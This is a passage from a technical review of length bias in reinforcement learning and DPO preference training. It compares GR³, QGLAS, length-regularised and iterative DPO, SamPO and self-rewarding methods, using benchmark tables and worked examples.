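For chat, Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 policies, without a reasoning mode, against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The table gives benchmark scores, with the mean number of tokens per answer in brackets. The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates, but the Arena-Hard scores are not adjusted for length.

| Policy | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
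|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| Qwen3-4B, GR³ | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| Qwen3-8B, GR³ | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

Plain GRPO at least doubled the length of the answers. GR³ kept them close to their original length and scored at least as well on both benchmarks. The results favor GR³ most clearly on the 4B model, where plain GRPO raised the Arena-Hard score by 19 points but lowered the length-controlled win rate by 6, while GR³ raised both. During training, GRPO's answers grew steadily, while GR³'s grew at first and then became shorter.

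The coefficient behind these results is only 0.00133, so an answer twice as long as its group's average loses about 0.13% of its reward relative to an average-length one. The penalty probably has such a large effect because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. When the sigmoid pushes several high scores close to 1, they nearly tie, and even a tiny penalty can determine which answers training favours.

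### GR³ on tasks with checkable answers

In maths and coding, a program can check the result, so the reward contains no learned preference for length. The policy may still write long reasoning to slightly improve its chance of a correct answer. For these tasks the team used $\alpha = 0.33$, about 250 times the chat value. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, a reasoning model, again with mean tokens in brackets.

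| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 52.4 (13,213) | 57.1 (11,079) | 60.1 (7,923) |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 39.4 (14,032) | 44.7 (12,540) | 46.9 (8,582) |
| MATH500 (maths) | 92.1 (3,994) | 92.1 (5,006) | 94.0 (1,764) |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 37.7 (11,496) | 42.4 (10,956) | 41.6 (7,504) |
| MultiPL-E (code) | 69.7 (4,121) | 71.1 (4,794) | 70.9 (2,127) |

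GR³ used 28% to 65% fewer tokens than GRPO and scored higher on maths but slightly lower on coding. Other methods shortened responses more but often lost accuracy. DLER used only 3,272 tokens on AIME 2024 but scored 49.5, below the untrained model. Raising GR³'s own coefficient to 1 also reduced accuracy, lowering a 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 45.2 to 34.9.

These results support GR³ as a way to save tokens, but they provide little evidence about length bias. With binary rewards, multiplying the reward by a length factor penalises only correct answers, which all have the same quality score. A learned reward gives different scores to answers that may all be acceptable, so the length factor and small differences in quality both affect which answer gets the higher reward.

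### Adding length after quality has set the direction

In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) applied GR³ with $\alpha = 0.3$ to stored groups of answers. They counted how often the length penalty changed the sign of an advantage, so that training would discourage an answer it had previously encouraged, or the reverse. This happened to 5.1% of answers with a learned reward model, 18.6% with a judge model using rubrics and 11.5% with a judge giving overall scores. When they converted the same rewards to pass or fail, the rates were all below 0.7%.

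Their alternative is quality-gated length advantage shaping (QGLAS). It first calculates the advantage $A_i$ from quality rewards alone, then adds a bonus:

$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \lambda_g h_i$$

Only answers that have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average positive-advantage answer receive the bonus. For these, $h_i$ grows with the percentage by which the answer is shorter than that average, reaching its maximum of 1 at 50%, and for all other answers it is zero. The bonus only makes positive advantages larger, so no advantage can change sign.

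The strength $\lambda_g$ depends on how clearly quality separates the good answers. Let $s_{\text{all}}$ be the distance from the group's 25th-percentile reward to its highest reward, and $s_+$ the range of rewards among answers with a positive advantage. In the team's experiments, which omitted the division by the standard deviation,

$$\lambda_g = s_{\text{all}}\Big[\beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\Big(1-\frac{s_+}{s_{\text{all}}}\Big)\Big]$$

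with the ratio $s_+/s_{\text{all}}$ capped at 1. The main settings were $\beta_{\min} = 0.3$ and $\beta_{\max} = 0.6$. If the good answers have nearly equal rewards, $s_+$ is small and shortness counts for more.

An invented group of four answers shows the difference between the two methods. The advantages below are rewards minus the group mean.

| Answer | Reward | Tokens | Advantage from quality | With GR³, α = 0.3 | With QGLAS |
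|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 600 | +0.060 | −0.004 | +0.060 |
| B | 0.58 | 300 | +0.040 | +0.056 | +0.078 |
| C | 0.50 | 200 | −0.040 | +0.017 | −0.040 |
| D | 0.48 | 500 | −0.060 | −0.069 | −0.060 |

GR³ discourages the best answer, A, and encourages C, which is short but below average in quality. Its calibration condition still holds in this group, since $0.60/1.3 = 0.46$ exceeds the mean rescaled reward of 0.42. But the condition covers a top answer of average length, and A is 50% longer than average. QGLAS ranks B above A because B is almost as good and half as long. It leaves the other advantages unchanged.

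### How QGLAS compared with GR³ and GRLC

Weng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 13,000 open-ended prompts with a Skywork reward model. They used quality-only training, GR³ and GRLC as baselines, and set the strength of each length-control method so that responses were about a third shorter than with quality-only training. The scores average three tests: IFBench, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and the hard-prompt and creative-writing parts of Arena-Hard. The mean number of tokens, including reasoning, is in brackets.

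| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gain kept | GLM-4.7-Flash | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 (3,792) | – | 43.0 (6,571) | – |
| Quality only | 32.0 (4,207) | 100% | 60.3 (7,199) | 100% |
| GR³ | 29.2 (2,824) | 75.5% | 55.1 (4,780) | 70.2% |
| GRLC | 29.1 (2,877) | 74.9% | 54.8 (4,935) | 68.3% |
| QGLAS | 32.3 (2,845) | 102.0% | 60.0 (4,904) | 98.4% |

"Gain kept" is the share of the improvement from quality-only training that remained under length control. QGLAS beat GR³ by 3.1 points on Qwen and 4.9 on GLM, and beat GRLC by 3.1 and 5.2. On Qwen, it beat both methods in all three repeated runs. Its advantage over them also held under Arena-Hard's own length adjustment and with a different judge. Its small lead over quality-only training on Qwen is within the noise.

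To test whether sign changes caused the loss, the team retrained with GR³ and set each reversed advantage to zero. This raised the share of the gain kept from 75.5% to 86.8% at nearly the same length. QGLAS with a constant $\lambda_g$ kept only 82.0%, so preserving signs isn't sufficient.

The comparison is less conclusive about GR³ in general. Li and colleagues halved the length of Qwen3-8B's Arena-Hard answers with no loss, but they used a different $\alpha$ and policies that wrote no separate reasoning. Weng and colleagues also tried a gentler sigmoid centred on each group's median score. With it, every coefficient they tried passed GR³'s calibration test, up to 0.6, which is about 450 times Li and colleagues' value for chat. GR³ may be insensitive to the units of its final reward, but the right coefficient seems to depend heavily on how the developer transforms the raw scores.

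### The feedback model's preference remains

All these methods correct the training signal but leave the feedback model unchanged, so it can still overrate a padded answer. If that answer's raw score is above the group's mean, QGLAS guarantees that its advantage stays positive. Weng and colleagues say that correcting an inaccurate quality reward is a separate problem from length control.

On IFBench, replacing the Skywork reward model reversed a drop in Qwen's score that length control with QGLAS had not prevented. Training on the Skywork reward alone lowered Qwen's score from 29.2 to 26.9, and QGLAS lowered it to 26.0. GLM's score fell from 53.0 to 40.1 with the Skywork reward alone and to 39.0 with QGLAS, which produced much shorter responses. When a Qwen3.5 judge replaced the reward model, quality-only training raised Qwen's score to about 33, with or without rubrics, and QGLAS roughly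 matched it using 28% to 29% fewer tokens.

Measuring length relative to the group also means that the penalty has no fixed idea of how long an answer should be. Answers of 200 and 300 tokens receive the same GR³ factors as answers of 2,000 and 3,000. Suppose the feedback model scores equally good answers as $q + bL$, with $q$ and $b$ positive. Multiplying by GR³'s factor then favours the longer answer whenever

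$$b\,\bar L > \alpha q$$

With $q = 1$, $b = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.33$, the penalty outweighs the length bonus when the mean length is below 330 tokens, and the reverse is true above that. A policy that starts with long answers could therefore learn to write even longer ones under the same penalty that shortens another policy's answers. The sigmoid used for chat limits this effect because it caps the bonus.

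The penalty also affects only the training run that uses it and leaves the feedback model unchanged. If the developer next uses the same model to label preference pairs, its scores will still contain the original length preference, and the next policy will learn that preference unless its own training includes a correction.

Neither team measured whether other traits of the answers changed, such as hedging, flattery or formatting. Li and colleagues report task scores, token counts and a few sample responses, and advise developers to watch for answers cut too short where safety depends on complete reasoning. Weng and colleagues add the sign changes and several checks on their judges. A policy that saved tokens by dropping its caveats and becoming overconfident could therefore have looked like a success in both papers.

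## Repeated preference training with a fixed reward model

Penalties in reinforcement learning act on a reward that the developer can read and change. DPO has no such reward, but it takes little enough compute to repeat, so developers often run it in rounds and label every batch with one fixed reward model.

### The reward inside the DPO loss

DPO starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. Solving it for the reward gives

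$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

As Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, $Z(x)$ cancels when this expression enters the Bradley-Terry formula, because both answers belong to the same prompt. Replacing the optimal policy with the one in training, $\pi_\theta$, gives the DPO loss:

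$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each of the two terms is an implicit reward, $r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is positive if training has made the answer more probable than it was under the reference policy, and negative if less probable. DPO in effect trains the policy as a reward model by raising the implicit reward of chosen answers above that of rejected ones.

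If the pairs covered every possible answer and training reached the minimum of the loss, DPO would produce the same policy as reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to the same labels. The covariance rule would apply unchanged, and only the labels could make answers longer. In practice, each prompt has a few pairs and training stops early, so the loss itself can also make answers longer.

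### Answers longer than any in the data

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) were the first to study length in DPO, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data and on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones (79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue, and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries). Yet the trained policies wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data. On dialogue, most of this growth happened in the first tenth of a pass through the data.

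To find the cause, the team computed the implicit reward on two sets of answers. On the answers in the preference data, it had little or no relation to length. On new answers from the trained policy, length explained 30% to 46% of its variance (a correlation of 0.55 to 0.68). The team concludes that implicit rewards, like separate reward models, favour longer answers when the answers are unlike those they were trained on. Xiao and colleagues also describe implicit rewards as weaker than separate reward models on unfamiliar data.

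Some of that correlation may be an artefact, however. An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and on the policy's own answers the sum tends to grow with length even if the policy has no preference for length. Suppose the reference policy picks between two words with equal probability at every position, and the trained policy picks the first word 60% of the time. Both write answers of the same lengths. On the trained policy's answers, each token adds on average

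$$\beta\,(0.6\log 1.2 + 0.4\log 0.8) \approx 0.02\,\beta$$

so a 200-token answer has twice the implicit reward of a 100-token one. On answers from the reference policy, each token subtracts about $0.02\,\beta$ on average, and the longer answer scores lower. The doubling of answer length is therefore better evidence of a problem than the correlation is.

### Adding length to the loss

Park and colleagues derive a length-regularised loss by subtracting $\alpha L$ from the reward before repeating the steps above:

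$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha\,\big(L_w - L_l\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The length term acts as a penalty even though it has a plus sign. When the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, the term already makes the loss small, so training does less to make the chosen answer more probable. It does more when the chosen answer is shorter. Each pair's influence on training is proportional to $\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is the expression inside $\sigma$ in the loss. At the start of training both implicit rewards are zero, so without the length term every pair has a weight of 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair has a weight of 0.27 if its chosen answer is 100 tokens longer and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter.

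The regularised policies' answers stayed much closer in length to the starting model's. A smaller $\beta$ normally gives longer answers. With the length term, policies trained at a small $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO policies trained at $\beta = 0.5$, but their win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. GPT-4, the judge, is biased toward long answers, but that bias cannot explain an advantage at equal length. In a longer dialogue run, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate early, and after that its answers only got longer, while the regularised policy's win rate kept improving for two passes through the data.

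All of this took place on fixed human preference data, where the policy's longer answers never return as training pairs.

### Three rounds with Starling-RM-34B

In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used the same loss in repeated training. They trained openchat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and kept the reward model, Starling-RM-34B, fixed. The prompts came from Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 had ranked answers from several models.

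Round one used ordinary DPO on Nectar's two top-ranked answers to each prompt. In rounds two and three, the current policy wrote two answers to each prompt, the one Starling scored higher was used as the chosen answer, and the loss included a length margin with $\alpha = 0.02$. Each round started from the previous round's policy and used it as the reference. The table gives results on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 Preview as the baseline, and on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems.

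| Policy | Mean length in characters | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openchat-3.5 | 1,376 | 17.7% | 12.4% | 72.02 |
| Round one, no margin | 2,058 | 29.4% | 30.5% | 73.69 |
| Round two, with margin | 1,938 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 66.41 |
| Round three, with margin | 2,045 | 50.5% | 50.3% | 65.81 |

Without the margin, two rounds of Starling's labels nearly tripled answer length after round one, to about 5,600 characters by round three. With the margin, length stayed almost flat.

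With the margin, answers stayed about 50% longer than the original model's. Liu and colleagues chose this length, leaving the margin out of round one because the strongest models on AlpacaEval wrote about 2,000 characters. GPT-4 Preview's answers averaged 2,049, which is probably why the raw and length-controlled win rates in round three are so close.

A value of 0.02 is a strong penalty. For two answers that differ by 100 tokens, the margin is 2. At the minimum of the loss, the policy then makes the longer answer relatively more probable only if that answer wins more than $\sigma(2)$, or 88%, of such comparisons. The margin held length steady only because it was strong enough to offset the pressure from Starling's labels.

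The pressure toward longer answers remained after round three. When the team sampled eight answers per prompt from the final policy and kept the one Starling scored highest, the mean length rose from 2,045 to 2,259 characters. With 64 samples, it rose to 2,340. Because Starling was comparing answers to the same prompt, these results show the kind of length preference that changes a policy. Some of that preference may be justified, since the length-controlled win rate also rose, to 58.7% with eight samples and 61.6% with 64. But a fourth round without the margin would probably have made answers longer again.

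### How much the margin helped

The paper gives two length-controlled win rates for the unpenalised run in round three, 12% in its text and 45.5% in its results table. The text probably reports the gap between the raw and length-controlled rates by mistake, since the table's raw win rate is 57.6%, which is 12.1 points higher. A rate of 12% would mean that the extra length had ruined the policy. If the table is right, the unpenalised policy still improved a great deal on round one, and the margin added five points.

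Results on other tests were mixed. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, the policy trained with the margin scored 7.02, compared with 6.41 without it and 6.59 for openchat-3.5. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, it won 20.7% of comparisons, compared with 18.1% without the margin. But the policy from a single round of ordinary DPO won 22.1%, so two more rounds did not help on Arena-Hard, even with length controlled.

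The largest loss was on GSM8K, where the score fell from 73.69 after round one to 65.81 after round three. Nearly all of the fall came in round two, when the policy began training on its own answers, Starling began labelling them, and the margin came into use. The paper gives no GSM8K score for the unpenalised run, so the margin may not be responsible, but it is a plausible cause because a maths solution often needs its intermediate steps. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, describes a similar trade-off, in which length-regularised DPO helped control verbosity but risked penalising the longer answers that complex tasks require.

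### AIPO's explanation: pairs that are too similar

Starling's preference for longer answers is one explanation for the growth to 5,600 characters. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) suggests another explanation, that the DPO loss lengthens answers when both answers in a pair come from the policy itself.

In one experiment, Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained on prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, while a small reward model called PairRM chose the preferred answer in each pair. The trained policy wrote 1,623 characters on average when the training answers came from other models and 2,198 when they came from Mistral itself. Spreading the same number of pairs over more rounds improved scores but made the policy's answers even longer.

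The policy's own paired answers were more alike than the pairs from other models, with sentence similarity scores of 0.86 and 0.64. The policy also gave its own chosen and rejected answers almost the same log-probability (−107.8 and −110.4), compared with −361.5 and −461.1 for answers from other models. The team hypothesizes that DPO has to force apart the probabilities of two nearly identical answers, which produces excessively large updates and a policy that writes long, uninformative text.

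This could explain large updates, but not why they should make answers longer. If the preferred answer in each pair of similar answers were chosen by coin flip, each answer would be pushed up as often as down and the average first update would be zero, so a consistent push toward longer answers must have another cause.

A length preference in the reward model, PairRM, is another possible explanation. Answers from different models often differ clearly in quality, while two answers from one policy may be equally good and differ mainly in length. For such pairs, even a small length preference would decide many more of the labels. The experiment changed the answers and the labels together, so it can't distinguish this explanation from the team's.

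Their remedy doesn't settle the question either. Write $s_\theta = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$ for how strongly the policy prefers the chosen answer, and $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the same quantity under the reference policy. DPO's loss is then $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(s_\theta - s_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$, and AIPO changes it to

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(s_\theta - (1+\alpha)\,s_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big)$$

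plus a term that keeps the chosen answers probable. (This $\alpha$ is not a charge per token.) Without that extra term, the optimal policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1+\alpha}\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Raising the reference probabilities to a power above 1 favours answers that were already probable, and these are usually shorter. Mistral's own answers had a log-probability of about −0.27 per token. With $\alpha = 0.05$, an extra 100 tokens at that rate multiply an answer's probability by a further $e^{-1.35}$, or about a quarter. AIPO therefore includes a kind of length penalty. The team acknowledges the resemblance to length regularisation but says the two differ, because the correlation between $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the difference in length is only −0.47.

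AIPO produced shorter answers than an existing Mistral policy trained by repeated DPO with the same prompts and reward model (2,423 characters against 2,736). AIPO also had a higher length-controlled win rate (29.6% against 26.4%). A loss that penalises length would help whether the extra length came from DPO or from PairRM.

### The sum over tokens

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) make a different argument against the loss in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*. The loss sums log-probabilities, so a longer answer contributes more terms to its implicit reward. They argue that when the chosen answer is much longer than the rejected one, the sum exaggerates its reward advantage, and that such pairs dominate training.

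*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) also concludes that DPO prioritizes pairs with longer chosen answers, but its measurements contradict that mechanism. On 1,000 random pairs, the loss was large when the chosen answer was longer and small when it was shorter. If length had exaggerated the chosen answer's lead, the loss would have been small when that answer was longer. The word-choice example above shows how both effects could occur, because extra tokens can raise or lower an implicit reward depending on whose answers it scores. Training on fixed data often makes both answers in a pair less probable, and a longer chosen answer then accumulates more negative terms.

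*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses derivatives to argue that training favours length. The loss is more sensitive to an answer's probability when that probability is low, and long answers have low probabilities. But the derivatives with respect to the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers are always equal in size and opposite in sign, so this sensitivity doesn't show that training favours length.

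The experiments are more informative than the derivations. Lu and colleagues proposed SamPO, which compares the two answers using an equal number of randomly sampled tokens from each. On UltraFeedback, they obtained these mean lengths in tokens:

| Starting model | Before training | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu2-13B | 262 | 372 | 339 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 421 | 422 | 375 |

Both losses used the same labels, so the difference between DPO and SamPO comes from the loss. For Tulu, SamPO removed 33 of the 110 tokens that DPO had added (30%). That may overstate the contribution of DPO's loss, because SamPO made Llama's answers shorter than before training, which suggests that SamPO itself shortens answers. DPO left Llama's length unchanged on the same data, so its loss does not lengthen answers for every model.

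There is also evidence that summing over tokens is not the main cause of longer answers in repeated training. SimPO, a variant of DPO, divides each answer's log-probability by its length, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) recommends as a direct remedy for verbosity. Yet when Shen, Wang and colleagues trained policies in rounds on their own answers, the policies trained with SimPO came to write much longer answers than those trained with the other losses they tried.

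### What happens when the labels change

Two more recent experiments show how much the labels matter. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) used DPO to train on pairs in which the chosen answer was the one from the larger model, then had GPT-4o relabel the answers and trained again. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer, which the paper attributes to judge models' known preference for long answers.

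*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a study of teaching a model new facts, used short chosen answers and long rejected ones, the reverse of the usual imbalance. Ordinary DPO moved the model's answers to multiple-choice questions toward the short chosen ones, at 15 words. With SamPO, the model gave just the bare answer, in two words. The study's own variant, designed to cancel differences in style, made the answers too long. They averaged 200 words at the best checkpoint and 382 at the final one, and between 3% and 14% ran past 1,000 words. The paper identifies this as the growth beyond the training data that Park and colleagues had described.

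So DPO follows a strong length preference in the labels, whether for longer or shorter responses. The overshoot shows that removing this preference doesn't guarantee stable lengths.

### Correcting the labeller or the loss over four rounds

In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing both explanations in repeated training. They trained a Mistral-7B policy for four rounds. In each round, a fixed PairRM labelled two new answers to each of 5,000 prompts. One version subtracted a length penalty from PairRM's scores before labelling. Another left the labels unchanged and used the length-regularised loss with $\alpha = 0.01$.

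| Method | Mean length in characters | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Initial DPO policy | 1,409 | 9.93% |
| Repeated DPO | 1,709 | 13.13% |
| Penalty on the labelling scores | 1,689 | 12.19% |
| Length term in the loss | 1,613 | 13.07% |

Repeated DPO made responses 300 characters longer. Penalising length in the labels reduced this increase by 20 characters, while the length term in the loss reduced it by 96. The two corrections may not have been equally strong, since a small penalty reverses few labels, so this difference only tentatively supports the view that correcting the labeller is not enough. Liu et al. held length steady with an $\alpha$ twice as large, but they used a different policy and reward model.

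Kim, Yoon and colleagues got a better result by changing what the policy wrote. Their method assigns each prompt a set of preferred features, such as conciseness or vividness, and instructs the policy to follow them. The features appear in the same proportions as in the original human data. After four rounds, answers averaged 1,187 characters, compared with 1,135 for the initial policy, and the length-controlled win rate was 15.24%. The labels came from the policy's implicit reward instead of PairRM. With the same kind of self-labelling but no assigned features, answers averaged 2,412 characters. Keeping some concise answers in every batch may have prevented long ones from becoming dominant.

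### The moving reference policy

Repeated DPO usually updates the reference policy as well as the data, and updating the reference policy can change response length even without new labels. Lu and colleagues tested this by updating the reference policy during training while keeping the same preference pairs. Tulu's answers grew from 372 to 400 tokens and a Pythia model's summaries grew from 54 to 67, but Llama's outputs shrank from 422 to 403.

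The reference policy also affects quality, even when the reward model stays the same. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), ordinary repeated DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.7% in round two and fell to 23.4% in round three. Using an average of earlier policies as the reference gave 31.6% in round three, and a combination with learned weights gave 38.8%.

### An unbiased labeller may not be enough

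The labels have a large effect on length, since changing them can reverse whether answers get longer or shorter. It is harder to measure how much of the growth in length the loss causes, because a loss that penalises length or holds the policy closer to the reference would shorten answers whatever the cause. When Lu and colleagues trained Tulu on the same labels with different losses, SamPO removed 30% of the growth and TDPO, which adds a KL constraint on each token, removed 75%. The length-regularised loss left answers slightly shorter than before training, at 250 tokens.

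If the loss or the moving reference adds even a little length each round, a labeller with no length preference would not stop answers from getting longer. Answers that grew by 2% per round would be 22% longer after ten rounds, and the new labels would contain no sign of the cause.

A length term in the loss can offset growth in length from any of these sources, which is an advantage over correcting the labeller alone. The right $\alpha$ then depends on the policy and the reference as well as the reward model, so a developer would have to set it by measuring the policy's answer lengths, and perhaps adjust it each round.

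A cleaner experiment would train the policy for several rounds on pairs of its own answers, with labels chosen by coin toss or balanced so that the longer answer wins exactly half the time for each prompt. Any growth in length under coin-toss labels could only come from the training method, while growth that appeared only with the reward model's labels would be due to those labels.

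## Models that judge their own answers

Most of the repeated DPO experiments used Starling or PairRM as the reward model and kept it fixed while the policy changed. A developer can also have the policy label its own answers, so that each round of training changes the labeller too. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) call any such repeated loop self-improvement if it runs without ongoing human annotation.

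A changing judge alters the arithmetic of drift. With a fixed reward, $k$ rounds multiply an answer's starting probability by $e^{kr/\beta}$. If the judge gives reward $r_i$ in round $i$, the rewards add up instead:

$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

Suppose the judge's scores include an unjustified bonus of $b$ per token in the first round. If the bonus stays the same, it adds up to $10b$ over ten rounds. If training raises the bonus by 20% each round, the total is about $26b$, and if training lowers it by 20% each round, the total is about $4.5b$. Answer length therefore depends on how each round changes the model's judging as well as its writing.

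### Self-Rewarding

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried this with Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, which gave a model called M1. Each round then had three steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each new prompt.
2. The same model scores each answer three times on a five-point scale, and the team takes the average.
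3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair for DPO, unless their scores are equal.

M1's labels trained M2, and M2's labels trained M3.

Under the scoring prompt, an answer can earn up to five points. The first four are for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, and being comprehensive and well organised. Only the fifth requires an answer without extraneous information. A padded answer can therefore earn four points, while an answer that leaves something out may miss some of those four.

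| Model | Rounds of preference training | Mean answer length | Win rate on AlpacaEval | Judge's agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0 | 1,092 | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| M2 | 1 | 1,552 | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| M3 | 2 | 2,552 | 20.4% | 81.7% |

Answers grew by 42% in the first round of preference training and by 64% in the second. (The paper gives no unit for length, but AlpacaEval normally counts characters.) The judge's preference for longer answers may have strengthened, but the second round also used 6,942 pairs, compared with 3,964 in the first, so more training could explain the faster growth.

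The win rates are not adjusted for length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may account for part of the improvement. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and the later models did better there too.

The judge's agreement with people rose while the answers more than doubled in length, but the judge may still have favoured longer answers because of their length. The test used human rankings from OpenAssistant, where people had usually preferred the longer answer, so a judge could agree with people more often by favouring length more strongly.

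Self-Rewarding corrected neither the judge nor its labels for length.

### Actor, judge and meta-judge

Self-Rewarding trains a model to write better answers, but after the initial fine-tuning its judging improves only as a side effect. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, added training for the judge. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned it on the earlier judging examples, and used the resulting model in three roles:

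- The actor writes seven answers to each prompt.
- The judge scores each answer 11 times, with a written explanation each time, using the same five-point prompt as Self-Rewarding. The average is the answer's score.
- The meta-judge reads two of these judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one.

The team uses the judge's scores to build pairs of answers that train the actor, and the meta-judge's choices to build pairs of judgments that train the judge. For the judgment pairs, the team takes the answer to each prompt whose 11 scores vary the most, since the judge is least certain about it. The meta-judge compares the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and the team converts the results into Elo ratings. The highest-rated judgment becomes the chosen one and the lowest-rated becomes the rejected one. DPO then trains the model on both kinds of pair together.

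The meta-judge tended to prefer longer judgments, so the team dropped pairs whose chosen judgment exceeded a length limit. This filter keeps the judge's explanations short but doesn't address a preference for long answers, so the team added a separate rule for that.

### Choosing a short winner and a long loser

Self-Rewarding pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Wu and colleagues instead treat answers with nearly the same score as equally good and use length to choose between them. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest scores among the answers to a prompt. A parameter $\rho$ between 0 and 1 sets the width of two tiers:

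$$\text{top tier: } S \ge S_{\max} - \rho\,(S_{\max}-S_{\min})$$

$$\text{bottom tier: } S \le S_{\min} + \rho\,(S_{\max}-S_{\min})$$

The chosen answer is the shortest in the top tier, and the rejected answer is the longest in the bottom tier. With five invented answers and $\rho = 0.4$, the top tier starts at 4.4 and the bottom tier ends at 4.2:

| Answer | Score | Characters | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
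| A | 4.8 | 2,600 | Top |
| B | 4.5 | 1,800 | Top |
| C | 4.3 | 1,200 | Neither |
| D | 4.1 | 2,300 | Bottom |
| E | 3.8 | 1,500 | Bottom |

By score alone, A would be chosen over E and would be 1,100 characters longer. Under the rule, B is chosen over D and is 500 characters shorter. C is the shortest answer but falls in neither tier. At $\rho = 0.1$, each tier would contain only one answer, so the pair would again be A and E.

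The rule reduces the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers. The scores of A and E differ by 1.0, but those of B and D differ by only 0.4. If $\rho$ is below 0.5, the chosen answer always outscores the rejected one by at least $(1-2\rho)(S_{\max}-S_{\min})$, which is 0.2 here. Above 0.5 the tiers overlap, and at 1 the scores have no effect and the rule pairs the shortest answer with the longest.

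Adding a constant to all the scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change which pair the rule selects, so the rule avoids the problem with units that affects additive length penalties. But it can't distinguish padding from useful detail. If A's extra 800 characters contain something the reader needs, training on B over D discards it.

The rule also corrects only the labels. The judge still scores A higher than B, and nothing in its own training corrects that.

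### Four rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct

Each round used 5,000 new prompts. For comparison, the team ran Self-Rewarding from the same starting model, with the selection rule available but without training the judge. Lengths are in characters, and win rates are length-controlled.

| Round | Meta-Rewarding: ρ | Length | Win rate | Self-Rewarding: ρ | Length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
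| Start | – | 1,943 | 25.47% | – | 1,943 | 25.47% |
| 1 | 0 | 1,949 | 27.85% | 0 | 1,983 | 26.93% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 2,001 | 32.66% | 0 | 1,940 | 30.38% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 2,064 | 35.45% | 0 | 1,967 | 34.87% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2,003 | 39.44% | 0.1 | 2,005 | 35.49% |

In round one, both runs replaced the rule with a filter that dropped pairs whose chosen answer exceeded 2,500 characters.

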